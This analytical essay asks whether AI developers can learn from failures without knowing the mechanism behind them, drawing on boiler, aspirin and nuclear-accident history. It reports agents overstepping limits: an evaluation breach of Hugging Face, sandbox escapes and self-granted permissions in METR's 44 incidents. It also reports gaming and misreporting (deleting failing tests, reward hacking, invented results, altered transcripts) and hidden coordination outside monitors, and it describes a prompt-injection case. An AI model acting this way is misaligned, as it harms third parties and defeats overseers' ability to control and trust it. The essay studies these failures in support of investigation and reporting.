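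Neither cause explains Roose's conversation well. He had encouraged the chatbot to talk about its dark side, which may account for its remarks about hacking and breaking rules. But he did not flirt with it. He told it he was happily married and tried to change the subject. The chatbot also does not seem to have lost track of his questions. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave sensible advice and then went back to declaring its love.

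Microsoft's main remedy was to limit the length of conversations. *Microsoft to launch Bing chatbot on smartphones after curbing its wayward A.I.* (O'Brien, 2023) reported that the company had also told the chatbot to avoid tough questions, and that it was extending the service to phones less than a week after these fixes. In April, Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) called the problem "conversational drift" and again attributed it to very long sessions. Yet according to Kahn, some users had encountered Sydney in quite short ones. The limit probably made the behaviour rarer, but developers could not learn from it what to change in the next model.

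An outsider commenting on the forum post *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned* proposed a deeper cause. The commenter argued that Sydney was a version of GPT-4 that had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training in which people's ratings steer a model towards polite and helpful answers, and later added that this had been confirmed. This explanation would be useful because it suggests a remedy, but it would explain only why training had not removed the bad behaviour, not why the model professed love instead of, for example, giving dull answers. To test the explanation, someone would have to hold the same long conversations with two versions of the model, one with the extra training and one without.

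The two documents Microsoft published give only a tentative behavioural account of the cause. Yudkowsky and Soares have good reason to see this as a company treating a symptom. The episode is weaker evidence that nobody could have found the cause. Roose reports that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said he didn't know why the chatbot had behaved as it did, but Scott was speaking the day after the conversation. Microsoft may have learned more later and kept it private.

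Scott also told Roose that such problems would be "impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but Fortune (2023) found that a user had already reported a hostile exchange with Sydney in November 2022. When the user threatened to report the chatbot, it replied that nobody would listen. Kahn mentions reports that the exchange happened during a trial in India. If Microsoft had read and acted on that complaint, it could have limited conversations before the launch without understanding the model any better.

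The supplement gives a more recent example from July 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that its makers might have pushed it in some other direction without being able to predict the effect, though they acknowledge that such mishaps can have several causes. A strange output does not by itself show that the fault is in the weights. Two months earlier, Grok had made remarks about South Africa that xAI traced to the system prompt.

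### What developers concede

Leading developers largely accept that they do not know why their systems work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and called this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. He credits his co-founder Chris Olah with the saying that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". He explains that developers set the conditions in which a system develops but cannot predict its exact form, much as a gardener cannot predict the exact shape of a plant.

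Amodei also concedes that when a usually accurate model makes a mistake, nobody can say precisely why. He adds that people can trick models into giving out dangerous information, and that the only way to find out whether a trick works is to try it.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite similar statements by Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, and by the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They also report that in 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the British Parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the opacity of AI models. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's research on the inner workings of models, replied that almost any researcher in the field should have known this was false. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim to the US Senate, later admitted that it was untrue.

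These concessions carry weight, because a company gains little by telling customers that it does not understand its product. Amodei did make his to win support for interpretability research, in which Anthropic has invested heavily. He also does not draw Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion. He expected interpretability to reliably diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, though he feared that AI might advance too fast for it. He compares AI to economies and snowflakes, which people understand in principle, and sometimes control, without understanding in detail. If that is possible for AI too, engineers could learn from some failures before anyone has explained the model.

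### Intellectual debt

Medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI's Hidden Unpayable Intellectual Debt* quotes at length a 2019 New Yorker essay in which Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, calls the result "intellectual debt." People build up this debt when they find out that something works, start using it, and leave the explanation for later. They sometimes find the explanation quickly, but the debt can also grow for decades.

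Zittrain's worry is about AI that works. A failure gives someone a reason to investigate, but when a system gives good answers, people come to depend on it without investigating, and the explanation is still missing when they finally need it. Fixes can also add to this intellectual debt. Suppose a company finds by trial and error that one extra sentence in the system prompt stops its chatbot from insulting people. The company now relies on a model and a sentence it cannot explain, and it will not know whether the sentence still works after the next update.

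The Algorithmic Bridge, a blog about AI, argues that when AI systems fail, "you try, you fail, and you learn pretty much nothing". It contrasts AI failures with the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which a faulty software update disabled 8.5 million devices. The engineers found the mistake quickly because they understood their software. Its example of an AI failure is a chess-playing robot that broke a seven-year-old boy's finger. Officials blamed the boy for moving too fast.

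"Pretty much nothing" is too strong, even for the robot. Its owners could have learned to keep children's hands away from the board while the arm was moving, whatever had happened in its software. Medicine, the source of several of Zittrain's examples, has also long learned from bad outcomes without knowing the mechanism, by comparing patients who received a treatment with patients who did not.

### The argument in premises

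The case can be set out in two premises and a conclusion:

1. A lasting lesson from a failure requires knowledge of the mechanism that produced it.
2. Developers do not know the mechanisms that produce their models' failures.
3. Therefore their fixes treat symptoms, and the same fault can produce other failures later.

Whether a lasting lesson requires knowing the mechanism behind a failure depends largely on what "lasting" means. If a lesson counts as lasting only when it includes the mechanism, the premise is true by definition, but then we can't infer from the conclusion whether the failure will recur. If "lasting" means that the failure doesn't recur, the premise is a prediction, and a single fix that holds without a known mechanism would refute it as a universal rule.

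The history of the Comet can support either side. The modifications made before anyone knew the cause failed, but the later fail-safe principle did not depend on knowing where a crack would start, although designers knew by then that repeated loads cause cracks. It is easier to defend the weaker premise that engineers who don't know the mechanism behind a failure have little basis for saying which other cases a fix will cover. That premise would be enough for Yudkowsky and Soares, because they believe there would be no second attempt with a superhuman AI.

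The premise about what developers know is empirical, and research could make it false. If it means that nobody has ever found the mechanism behind any failure, it is already too strong. Yudkowsky himself applauded a demonstration in which researchers traced a model's mistake about the numbers 9.9 and 9.11 to its internal activations. A fairer version is that developers do not know the mechanisms behind most serious failures, especially when large models act over many steps.

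The Hugging Face breach fits that version. OpenAI is training its models to stop when a task is broken, but nobody has shown what inside the research model made it keep going. If the agents attacked because they generally pursue a score by any available route, they may learn to stop when a task looks broken but still cheat when it looks sound. If they had learned a narrower habit of working around obstacles in impossible tasks, the new training might remove most of the problem. These explanations call for different remedies, but a transcript of the attack could look the same under either one. OpenAI's new rule on pausing suspicious runs does not depend on which explanation is true.

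## The case that engineers can learn without full understanding

Engineers in many fields rely on rules like OpenAI's rule about pausing suspicious runs. They notice which conditions lead to failures, change them, count the failures again, and turn whatever worked into a rule. Knowing the mechanism often helps them find a good rule sooner, but a rule that reduces failures and keeps them down makes people safer whether or not anyone can explain why it works. On this view, AI developers are in the usual position of people working with a young technology, and critics should judge them by how often their systems fail rather than by their theories.

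### Steam boilers, 1712 to 1915

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of an English mine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the founding work of thermodynamics, the theory of heat and work, in 1824. Physicists didn't settle the theory's basic laws until around 1850.

Boilers became much more dangerous around 1800, when Richard Trevithick and others began to use high-pressure steam. One of Trevithick's boilers exploded at Greenwich in 1803 and killed four men. He blamed careless operation and changed the design so that carelessness would matter less, which he could do without a theory of heat. His later boilers had two safety valves, only one of which the operator could adjust, and a lead plug that melted and let the steam out if the water ran low.

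American officials estimated in 1848 that 233 steamboat explosions had killed more than 2,500 people since 1816. In the 1830s the government had paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to investigate. The institute's experiments showed that a gradual rise in steam pressure could burst a boiler violently, and contradicted a popular theory that an overheated boiler turned water into hydrogen, which then exploded. Congress passed a weak law in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852, which required pressure tests, regular inspections and licences for engineers.

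Boilers on land went on exploding. In 1905 one destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts passed a boiler law two years later, and in 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a code that other states could adopt. It limited the working pressure P of a cylindrical boiler with a formula:

P = (S × t × E) / (R × F)

S is the strength of the steel, t is the thickness of the plate, E is the strength of the seam as a fraction of the plate's, R is the radius, and F is a "factor of safety", normally 5. For steel that breaks at 55,000 pounds per square inch, a plate half an inch thick, a seam 80 per cent as strong as the plate, and a radius of 30 inches, the formula without F gives a bursting pressure of about 733 pounds per square inch. Dividing that by F limits the operator to 147.

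The factor of 5 allowed for hidden flaws, corrosion and everything else that engineers could not calculate. A. A. Griffith did not publish his theory of how cracks spread until 1920, five years after the code, so engineers made boilers safer without fully understanding how they broke. But the rest of the formula is simple theory, and an inspector could use it to work out roughly how far a boiler was from bursting. AI developers have no similar way to measure how close an agent is to cheating.

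### Aspirin, 1899 to 1971

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899. Doctors knew what it did for their patients, but they didn't know how it worked until 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain, fever and inflammation.

A later episode bears more directly on learning from failures. Reye's syndrome is a rare and often fatal illness of the brain and liver that mostly affects children recovering from flu or chickenpox. Around 1980, American researchers compared children who had the syndrome with similar children who had only the infection. Those with the syndrome had taken aspirin far more often. Health authorities warned parents, and from 1986 American aspirin packets carried a warning. Reported American cases fell from 555 in 1980 to two or fewer a year between 1994 and 1997. Doctors still do not fully know how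 aspirin contributes to the illness, and Vane's discovery did not explain it.

The aspirin case counts against the premise that a lasting lesson always requires knowing the mechanism. Researchers found the fix by comparing groups of patients, and it has held for decades. However, the drug had been sold for about 80 years before anyone found the problem, and it stayed the same throughout. The fix was also blunt, since doctors stopped giving aspirin to most children.

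Knowing a mechanism does not rule out surprises either. Drug companies built on Vane's research to design painkillers that would be gentler on the stomach. Merck withdrew one of them, Vioxx, in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks.

### Rahimi, LeCun and "alchemy"

Machine learning researchers had their own argument about theory and practice in December 2017. Ali Rahimi, a Google researcher, compared machine learning to alchemy in an award speech at NIPS, one of the field's main conferences. He wanted society's systems to rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge, and not on alchemy", since such systems were already influencing healthcare and public debate (Synced, 2017).

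Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and wrong. He argued that engineering had almost always come before theory, as the telescope came before optical theory, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He likened Rahimi's complaint to criticising James Watt for not being Carnot. He also thought it was dangerous, because researchers had once neglected neural networks for more than ten years when nobody could prove that training them would work, even though it did in practice.

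LeCun and Rahimi disagreed less than this suggests. LeCun conceded that "we need better understanding of our methods", and said the right response was to work on it. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical approaches are important because they speed up work and fix immediate problems. He wanted simple theorems and experiments so that newcomers could learn what experienced builders knew by intuition, and said he was not asking for more mathematics for its own sake. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Benjamin Recht called for experiments like a physicist's, in which researchers change one thing at a time to explain what a complex system does.

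That request fits the boiler tradition well, as one of Rahimi's own examples shows. He had described a case in which a small change in how a computer rounded numbers ruined a network's training, apparently because the methods were mysteriously fragile. A colleague then found that the new rounding had changed one setting of the training algorithm from 0.999 to 1, which made the program divide by zero. *An Addendum to Alchemy* acknowledges that this was an ordinary software bug. Two other examples held up. In both, adding numbers in a different order led to a very different training result.

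### What theory has explained since

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, review what has changed. The most useful result in practice is the scaling law. A model's loss, the measure of its prediction error, falls in a regular way as developers add computing power C:

L = a × C^(−b)

Developers fit a and b to a series of small training runs, then predict the loss of a large one before they pay for it. If b were 0.05, ten times the computing power would lower the loss by about 11 per cent. Similar laws hold for the amount of data and the size of the network. But Simon and colleagues write that "we still do not know" why the loss follows such a law or what determines b. Theorists have begun to predict the exponent b from the data, including in work published in 2026, but nobody can do so reliably across realistic cases.

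Theory has got further with the training process itself. Near the bottom of a valley in the loss, where the curvature is λ, the rule for updating a weight becomes

new w = (1 − η × λ) × old w

where w is the distance from the bottom and η is the step size. If λ is greater than 2/η, every step overshoots by more than the last, and training should blow up. In 2021 researchers found that the curvature tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η and then stays there. Later work explained much of why it stays. In 2025, according to Simon and colleagues, Cohen and others published equations that closely track the whole course of training in realistic networks, provided that every step uses all the data. Developers of large language models use a small batch of data for each step, so the result does not yet cover them. Theorists have also worked out how to tune settings such as η on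 a small model and carry them over to a large one.

This is real progress on Rahimi's complaint, and most of it followed the order LeCun described, with observation before explanation. Yet Simon and colleagues say that training and using large models "remains more alchemy than science". They are optimistic because researchers can observe everything about training, including every weight at every step. In their view, the obstacle is complexity.

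Their theory also mostly describes averages. They compare it to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. An agent's decision to attack Hugging Face belongs to psychology, the field furthest from what the equations cover. A scaling law can predict that the next model will make fewer errors on average, but not that agents will set up a message board.

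### What developers can do without a mechanism

Besides forecasting the loss, a developer can run the old and new versions of a model on the same thousand tasks and count each version's failures. It can then release the new version to a small share of its users. If a chatbot handles 10 million conversations a day and 1 per cent go to the new version, a failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations will turn up about 100 times on the first day. Once someone notices the failure, the developer can act on it without first explaining it.

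The developer can then roll back to the earlier version. OpenAI did this in April 2025, a few days after releasing an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. Few older industries could do anything similar, since an airline, for example, cannot turn a fleet of new aircraft back into the old model overnight.

Rolling back a model works only for harm that ends once the model is withdrawn. OpenAI could shut down the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but the agents had already copied the private repositories. A company that has published a model's weights cannot get them back from everyone who has downloaded them.

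### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose an agent deletes a failing test in 1 of every 1,000 runs, and engineers reword its instructions to stop this. They run the new version 300 times and see no deletions. This is weak evidence that the rewording worked, because even if it had no effect, the chance of 300 runs without a deletion would be 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74 per cent.

For a failure rate p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers who want 95 per cent confidence need enough runs to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

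0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a fix has brought the failure rate below 1 in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 runs without a failure. This follows from the rule of three, a statistical shortcut in which showing that a rate is below p takes about 3/p runs without a failure. The 95 per cent means that if the true rate were still 1 in 1,000 or higher, a test this long would turn up at least one failure at least 95 per cent of the time. It is not the probability that the fix works. If the engineers plan in advance to tolerate one failure, they need about 4,700 runs.

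Common failures take far fewer runs to test than rare ones. If the agent had been deleting tests in 40 per cent of runs, six clean runs would be enough to show that the rate had fallen. Showing that a failure occurs in fewer than one in a million runs takes about 3 million clean runs. That may be feasible for short chatbot exchanges, but for an agent that works on one task for days, as some did in ExploitGym, even 3,000 runs require a great deal of computing.

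The calculation also assumes that the test runs are a random sample of the runs the agent will face in use. An agent might behave well on every task it can solve but break the rules on a tenth of the tasks it can't. If it can't solve 1 task in 100, it will break the rules in 1 run in 1,000. Engineers who test it only on solvable tasks can collect 3 million clean runs without learning anything about the problem.

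A fair sample can also go out of date. If the 22 per cent of ExploitGym tasks that no model had solved were all impossible, the imaginary agent would break the rules in 2.2 per cent of its runs there, 22 times as often as before, even though its weights had not changed. The formula also treats every run as independent. Thousands of clean runs by agents working alone would be weak evidence about agents that share a message board, where one post can set off hundreds of others.

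Running more tests is not enough if engineers test the wrong conditions, and to choose the right ones they need some idea of what matters. Boiler inspectors had a short list of things to check, including pressure, water level, corrosion and the state of the seams. Users can give a language model any text, so the list of conditions that might matter has no obvious end. Critics who stress the opacity of these models have a strong point here, because knowing the mechanism behind a failure could help engineers decide which conditions to test.

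### The charge that the pessimists' case cannot be tested

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who defend learning by trial, argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could prove wrong. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, and they begin by noting that their critics expect this work to destroy the world. They accept that nobody can demand direct evidence of a hostile superintelligence today. But they say a theory about present training methods should make predictions about present models, and Yudkowsky and Soares's theory seems to predict only what happens after it is too late to check.

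Yudkowsky and Soares cite present models, including chatbots that flattered users, cheated on coding tasks or praised Hitler, as signs that training produces alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all human behaviours, and rare. Yudkowsky and Soares consider good behaviour weak evidence against such drives, because developers trained the models to appear friendly. Barnett and colleagues respond that the same argument could be made about a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office, since a poisoner would do that too.

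Yudkowsky had answered the general charge more than a year earlier. In *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*, a dialogue from 2024, a salesman for a fraudulent investment scheme points out that every investor who withdrew their money after two years got back 144 per cent of it. He calls this the empirical view and dismisses any doubt as theory. But the payments fit an honest fund and a fraud equally well, so anyone who predicts the next payment is relying on a theory about the person behind it. Yudkowsky adds that being easier to refute does not make a claim more likely. For example, a single toss can refute the claim that a coin always lands heads, but not the claim that it is fair.

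He is right about the logic, but the evidence is still missing. People suspect a scheme that pays steady, high returns because they have seen many frauds, and they trust the cookies because they have known many colleagues. Both judgments depend on experience with similar cases, and nobody has that experience with superhuman AI.

Barnett and colleagues' positive evidence has a similar weakness. They say models became far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw problems and patched them. But GPT-1 could do little more than continue text, so some of the improvement came from models becoming able to follow instructions at all. And an agent that follows its user's instructions well may still attack a third party to carry them out.

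Both sides can cite the July breach, so it does not settle the dispute. Barnett and colleagues had written that the most plausible risks are those with precedents in existing systems, and they named reward hacking as one. The breach was reward hacking on a much larger scale. Yudkowsky and Soares can cite it as a case where training produced something the developers did not want. It would be better to test the narrower claim that engineers who do not know the mechanism behind a failure cannot tell which other cases a fix will cover. Before testing a fix, engineers could write down where they expect it to work and where they expect it to fail, then count how often they were right.

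### Boilers changed more slowly

The obvious objection to the boiler comparison is that thousands of people died while engineers learned, and more than a century passed between the explosion at Greenwich and the American code. Ignorance doesn't explain all of that delay, since the Franklin Institute finished its work in 1836 and Congress took another 16 years to pass a strong law. AI developers can also fail with less harm, because an agent can delete tests a thousand times in a sandbox without hurting anyone. This advantage depends on the sandbox containing the agent, which OpenAI's failed to do in July.

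The objection that AI changes too quickly is harder to answer. A boiler in 1915 was still a metal vessel full of steam, as it had been in 1803, so each rule engineers learned stayed useful and added to the others. AI companies replace their leading models every few months. A developer can keep its rules on permissions and pauses and rerun its old tests on the new model, but the earlier results don't carry over, so the count of clean runs restarts at zero. The old tests also cover only failures that somebody has already thought of.

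Barnett and colleagues reply that AI abilities grow gradually. They expect a long period in which AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but not in others, much as Microsoft is hard to shut down but cannot take over the world. Developers could find and correct problems during that period if small failures give warning of large ones. Yudkowsky and Soares expect these corrections to fail once an AI is strong enough to defeat everyone. The history of boilers doesn't settle this disagreement, because people were always left to investigate a boiler explosion.

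## The case that organisations and records are the main obstacle

Both sides of this disagreement concentrate on the AI system itself. Many people who study accidents look first at the organisation around the machine, including its operators, managers, procedures and records. They often find that somebody knew enough to prevent the accident, but the knowledge never reached the people who needed it. If AI incidents follow the same pattern, developers can learn a great deal from them without looking inside the network.

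### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to let it out. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the command to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. The operators also concluded from another instrument that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted.

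Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power, and they noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, warned his colleagues that the same mistake at higher power could damage a core. He wanted the company to send its customers clearer instructions, but it had not done so before the accident in Pennsylvania.

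The company already knew about the fault, the operators' mistake and a remedy, so a better theory of reactors would have done little to help. Later in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute to share such lessons with one another.

### Perrow, Cook and Leveson

The sociologist Charles Perrow opened his book *Normal Accidents* (1984) with the accident at Three Mile Island. He argued that such accidents are unavoidable in the long run in systems that have both "interactive complexity" and "tight coupling". Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that each event follows the last too quickly for anyone to step in. In a system with both properties, small faults that would be harmless on their own will sometimes combine into a disaster.

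During OpenAI's evaluation in July 2026, its agents turned an ordinary internal service into a message board, which nobody had planned. A discovery by one agent could spread to hundreds of others within hours.

Richard Cook, an anaesthetist, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that large systems always contain hidden faults, but their defences usually prevent any one fault from causing much harm. A disaster therefore needs several faults at once, and Cook thought people name a single root cause mostly because they want something to blame. He also warned that anyone who knows how an accident ended will find the early signs more obvious than they were at the time. The same hindsight may affect judgments of the OpenAI staff who let the evaluation continue in June.

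Cook's rejection of root causes can go too far. The court that investigated the Comet named one main cause, metal fatigue in the cabin, and aircraft makers learned a lot from that finding. But fatigue alone does not explain the second crash, which also depended on a misleading test in 1953 and a decision to resume flights before anyone had explained the first.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. Her *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) describes a system as layers of controllers, from software and operators up to managers and regulators, each keeping the layer below within safe limits. A controller needs a goal, a means of acting, information about what is happening, and an accurate picture of how the process behaves. If any of these is missing, an accident can follow even when no part has broken. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA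 lost in 1999 although its sensors and software worked as designed. Its legs probably produced a brief signal as they unfolded, which the software registered as a landing, so it shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground.

By this standard, OpenAI's staff had the means to act in July, since they could stop the evaluation. But OpenAI's monitors did not cover the agents' reasoning, and the people in charge did not know about the message board. Investigators could find both gaps, and OpenAI could close them, without examining any model weights.

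Perrow and Leveson draw different conclusions about what organisations can learn. Perrow thought extra safeguards often add complexity and so create new ways for a system to fail, and he wanted society to abandon nuclear power. Leveson thinks better control can prevent such accidents. So an expert may blame the organisation for an AI incident and still doubt that a better organisation could run the same system safely.

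### Which records each cause requires

Ezell and colleagues apply this tradition, including Leveson's work, to AI agents. In one of their examples, an agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions and sends its user's private information to a stranger. The weak filter that let the instructions through is a flaw in the system, and the malicious page is a condition in the agent's surroundings. The agent also erred by treating the page's text as an order.

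To test such explanations, they ask for activity logs, system documentation, some access to the system, and information about the agent's tools. In this example, investigators could use a log to see when the agent began to follow the page. They could test the filter to learn whether it normally catches such text, and check the details of the tools to learn why the agent was able to send private data to strangers.

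The right record can show that the obvious explanation for a failure is wrong. When a coding agent repeatedly fails to correct a bug, Ezell and colleagues point out that the scaffolding may have passed on only some of the error messages. The user may instead conclude that the model is not clever enough. An engineer with a log of the exact text that reached the model could find the problem in minutes and correct the scaffolding. Without that log, the developer might spend months training the model when the fault was in the scaffolding.

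### What an investigator can conclude with different access

Investigators rarely have all these records. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes an invented case in which a financial firm uses an assistant built on another company's model. Over several weeks, the assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training data, a false entry in the assistant's document store, a hidden instruction, an update to the model or a weak check on transactions.

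The company that made the model has full, or "white-box", access. It can look for the training examples responsible, compare the weights before and after an update, and study the activations. It can establish causes, and others with the same material can reproduce its findings. The financial firm has partial, or "grey-box", access to the prompts, logs, document store and record of tool use. It can find a false entry or a hidden instruction and rerun the parts it controls, but it cannot examine the model itself, so it can only estimate how likely it is that training caused the failure. A regulator called in afterwards may have only "black-box" access to the system's inputs and outputs. It has to query the model or build a substitute that imitates it, and its conclusions are the least certain.

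Hugging Face was in the outsider's position in July. Its forensic analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But the company could not tell from the analysis whose agents had carried them out, and it had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. Wijk and colleagues had roughly grey-box access, with transcripts but no model. Only OpenAI had full access. It also had the most to lose from an unflattering answer, and it has published no study of the model's activations.

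Investigators also need to act quickly, because activations and the text in the model's context disappear within moments unless someone saves them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore advise collecting the most short-lived evidence first. A provider may also update a model without telling anyone, and an outsider who then repeats the test is testing a different system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list proving which version was running as an unsolved problem. The European Commission wants providers to keep records before anything goes wrong because, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, the early signs are often lost or overwritten by the time a provider notices an incident.

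### METR's proposal and its 44 incidents

A week after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the breach, METR (2026) outlined how outside researchers could investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder's summary, investigators should establish which models took part, under what conditions and with what safeguards, and how the models' reasoning changed during the incident. They should also find out whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also wants to know whether particular reinforcement learning runs rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work.

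METR asks for complete transcripts, or the environments needed to recreate them, and for interviews with staff. It also wants researchers to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, and search the training data with automated classifiers for similar cases. For the most thorough investigations, it suggests retraining a model without some of the data to see what changes. All this could take weeks or months. When OpenAI gave METR's own researchers access the following month, they had six days and could not run the model behind most of the attack.

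Much of METR's list concerns experiments rather than records. METR wants better records and independent investigators, but it evidently does not expect records alone to explain an agent's behaviour.

It had reason to think the breach was part of a pattern. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought. The report, published in May, documented 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. They escaped from sandboxes, gave themselves extra permissions, invented results and tried to hide what they had done.

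METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates each incident on overreach, or how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted, and on deceptiveness, or what the agent did to avoid detection. An agent that openly uses a forbidden server would score high on overreach and low on deceptiveness, and a developer might respond with tighter permissions. An agent that stays within its permissions but fakes a result calls for better checking.

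The scales describe what the agents did without identifying the causes. The total of 44 also doesn't measure how common such behaviour is, because a developer that searches more of its transcripts will find more incidents. But two months before the breach, the catalogue showed that agents at leading companies were already getting out of sandboxes.

### What the law requires

METR depended on companies' cooperation for all of this. Several governments now require AI developers to report some incidents, but what they must report varies a good deal. The table compares California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the European Union's code of practice, as described in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

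| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first report | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Required contents | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use | Same as California | Timeline, harm, chain of events, the model's part in them, root cause, corrective action |
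| Later reports | Optional | Optional | Every 4 weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution |

The two American laws require reports of what happened but not of why it happened, and these reports are exempt from public records laws. The states will publish only yearly summaries that group incidents together and leave out names, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Other developers could learn from the summaries that something had gone wrong, but probably not enough to check their own systems for the same fault.

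The European code asks for the cause, but Ezell and colleagues noted that, as of a late draft, the EU had not explained how to conduct a root cause analysis or what evidence to use. Under the AI Act, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Developers may follow the code or show in some other way that they comply with the act. The Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026, as ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. That was about three weeks after the agents broke into Hugging Face.

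### Why the breach fell below California's threshold

On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require death or bodily injury, either after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights or after a developer loses control of a model. A third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. A cyberattack by an unsupervised model can count only if it is on that scale. Nobody has reported injuries or losses of that size from the Hugging Face breach.

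The last kind requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count. The breach comes closer to this definition. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure attacks on software rather than deception of OpenAI, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered parts of their own transcripts. The public learned of the alterations only on 26 August, after the hearing. They were apparently small tests, so officials might have reached the same answer anyway, but the law does not specify how to judge when such behaviour is serious enough.

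A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every security breach connected with an AI company. That limit is reasonable, since an office that receives thousands of trivial reports may miss the important ones. But SB 53 mostly determines which incidents must be reported by the harm they did, and harm is a poor guide to how much anyone can learn from an incident. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse hurt nobody, so a nuclear law with a similar threshold would not have required a report.

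New York's law would probably not have covered the breach either. It uses the same four definitions and had not yet taken effect. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 January 2027.

### GovAI's recommendations

OpenAI did notify the EU's authorities of the breach, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. But GovAI, a policy research organisation, points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. On 18 September 2026 it made seven recommendations to lawmakers:

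1. Require reports of near misses as well as harm.
2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to tell whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan their fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

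Aviation offers some support for the first and sixth. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. In 1976 NASA opened a confidential reporting system for American aviation, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, but notes that there was no agreed definition of a near miss for AI as of July 2025. An AI agent might attempt a blocked action thousands of times a day, so a useful definition would have to separate near misses from ordinary failed attempts.

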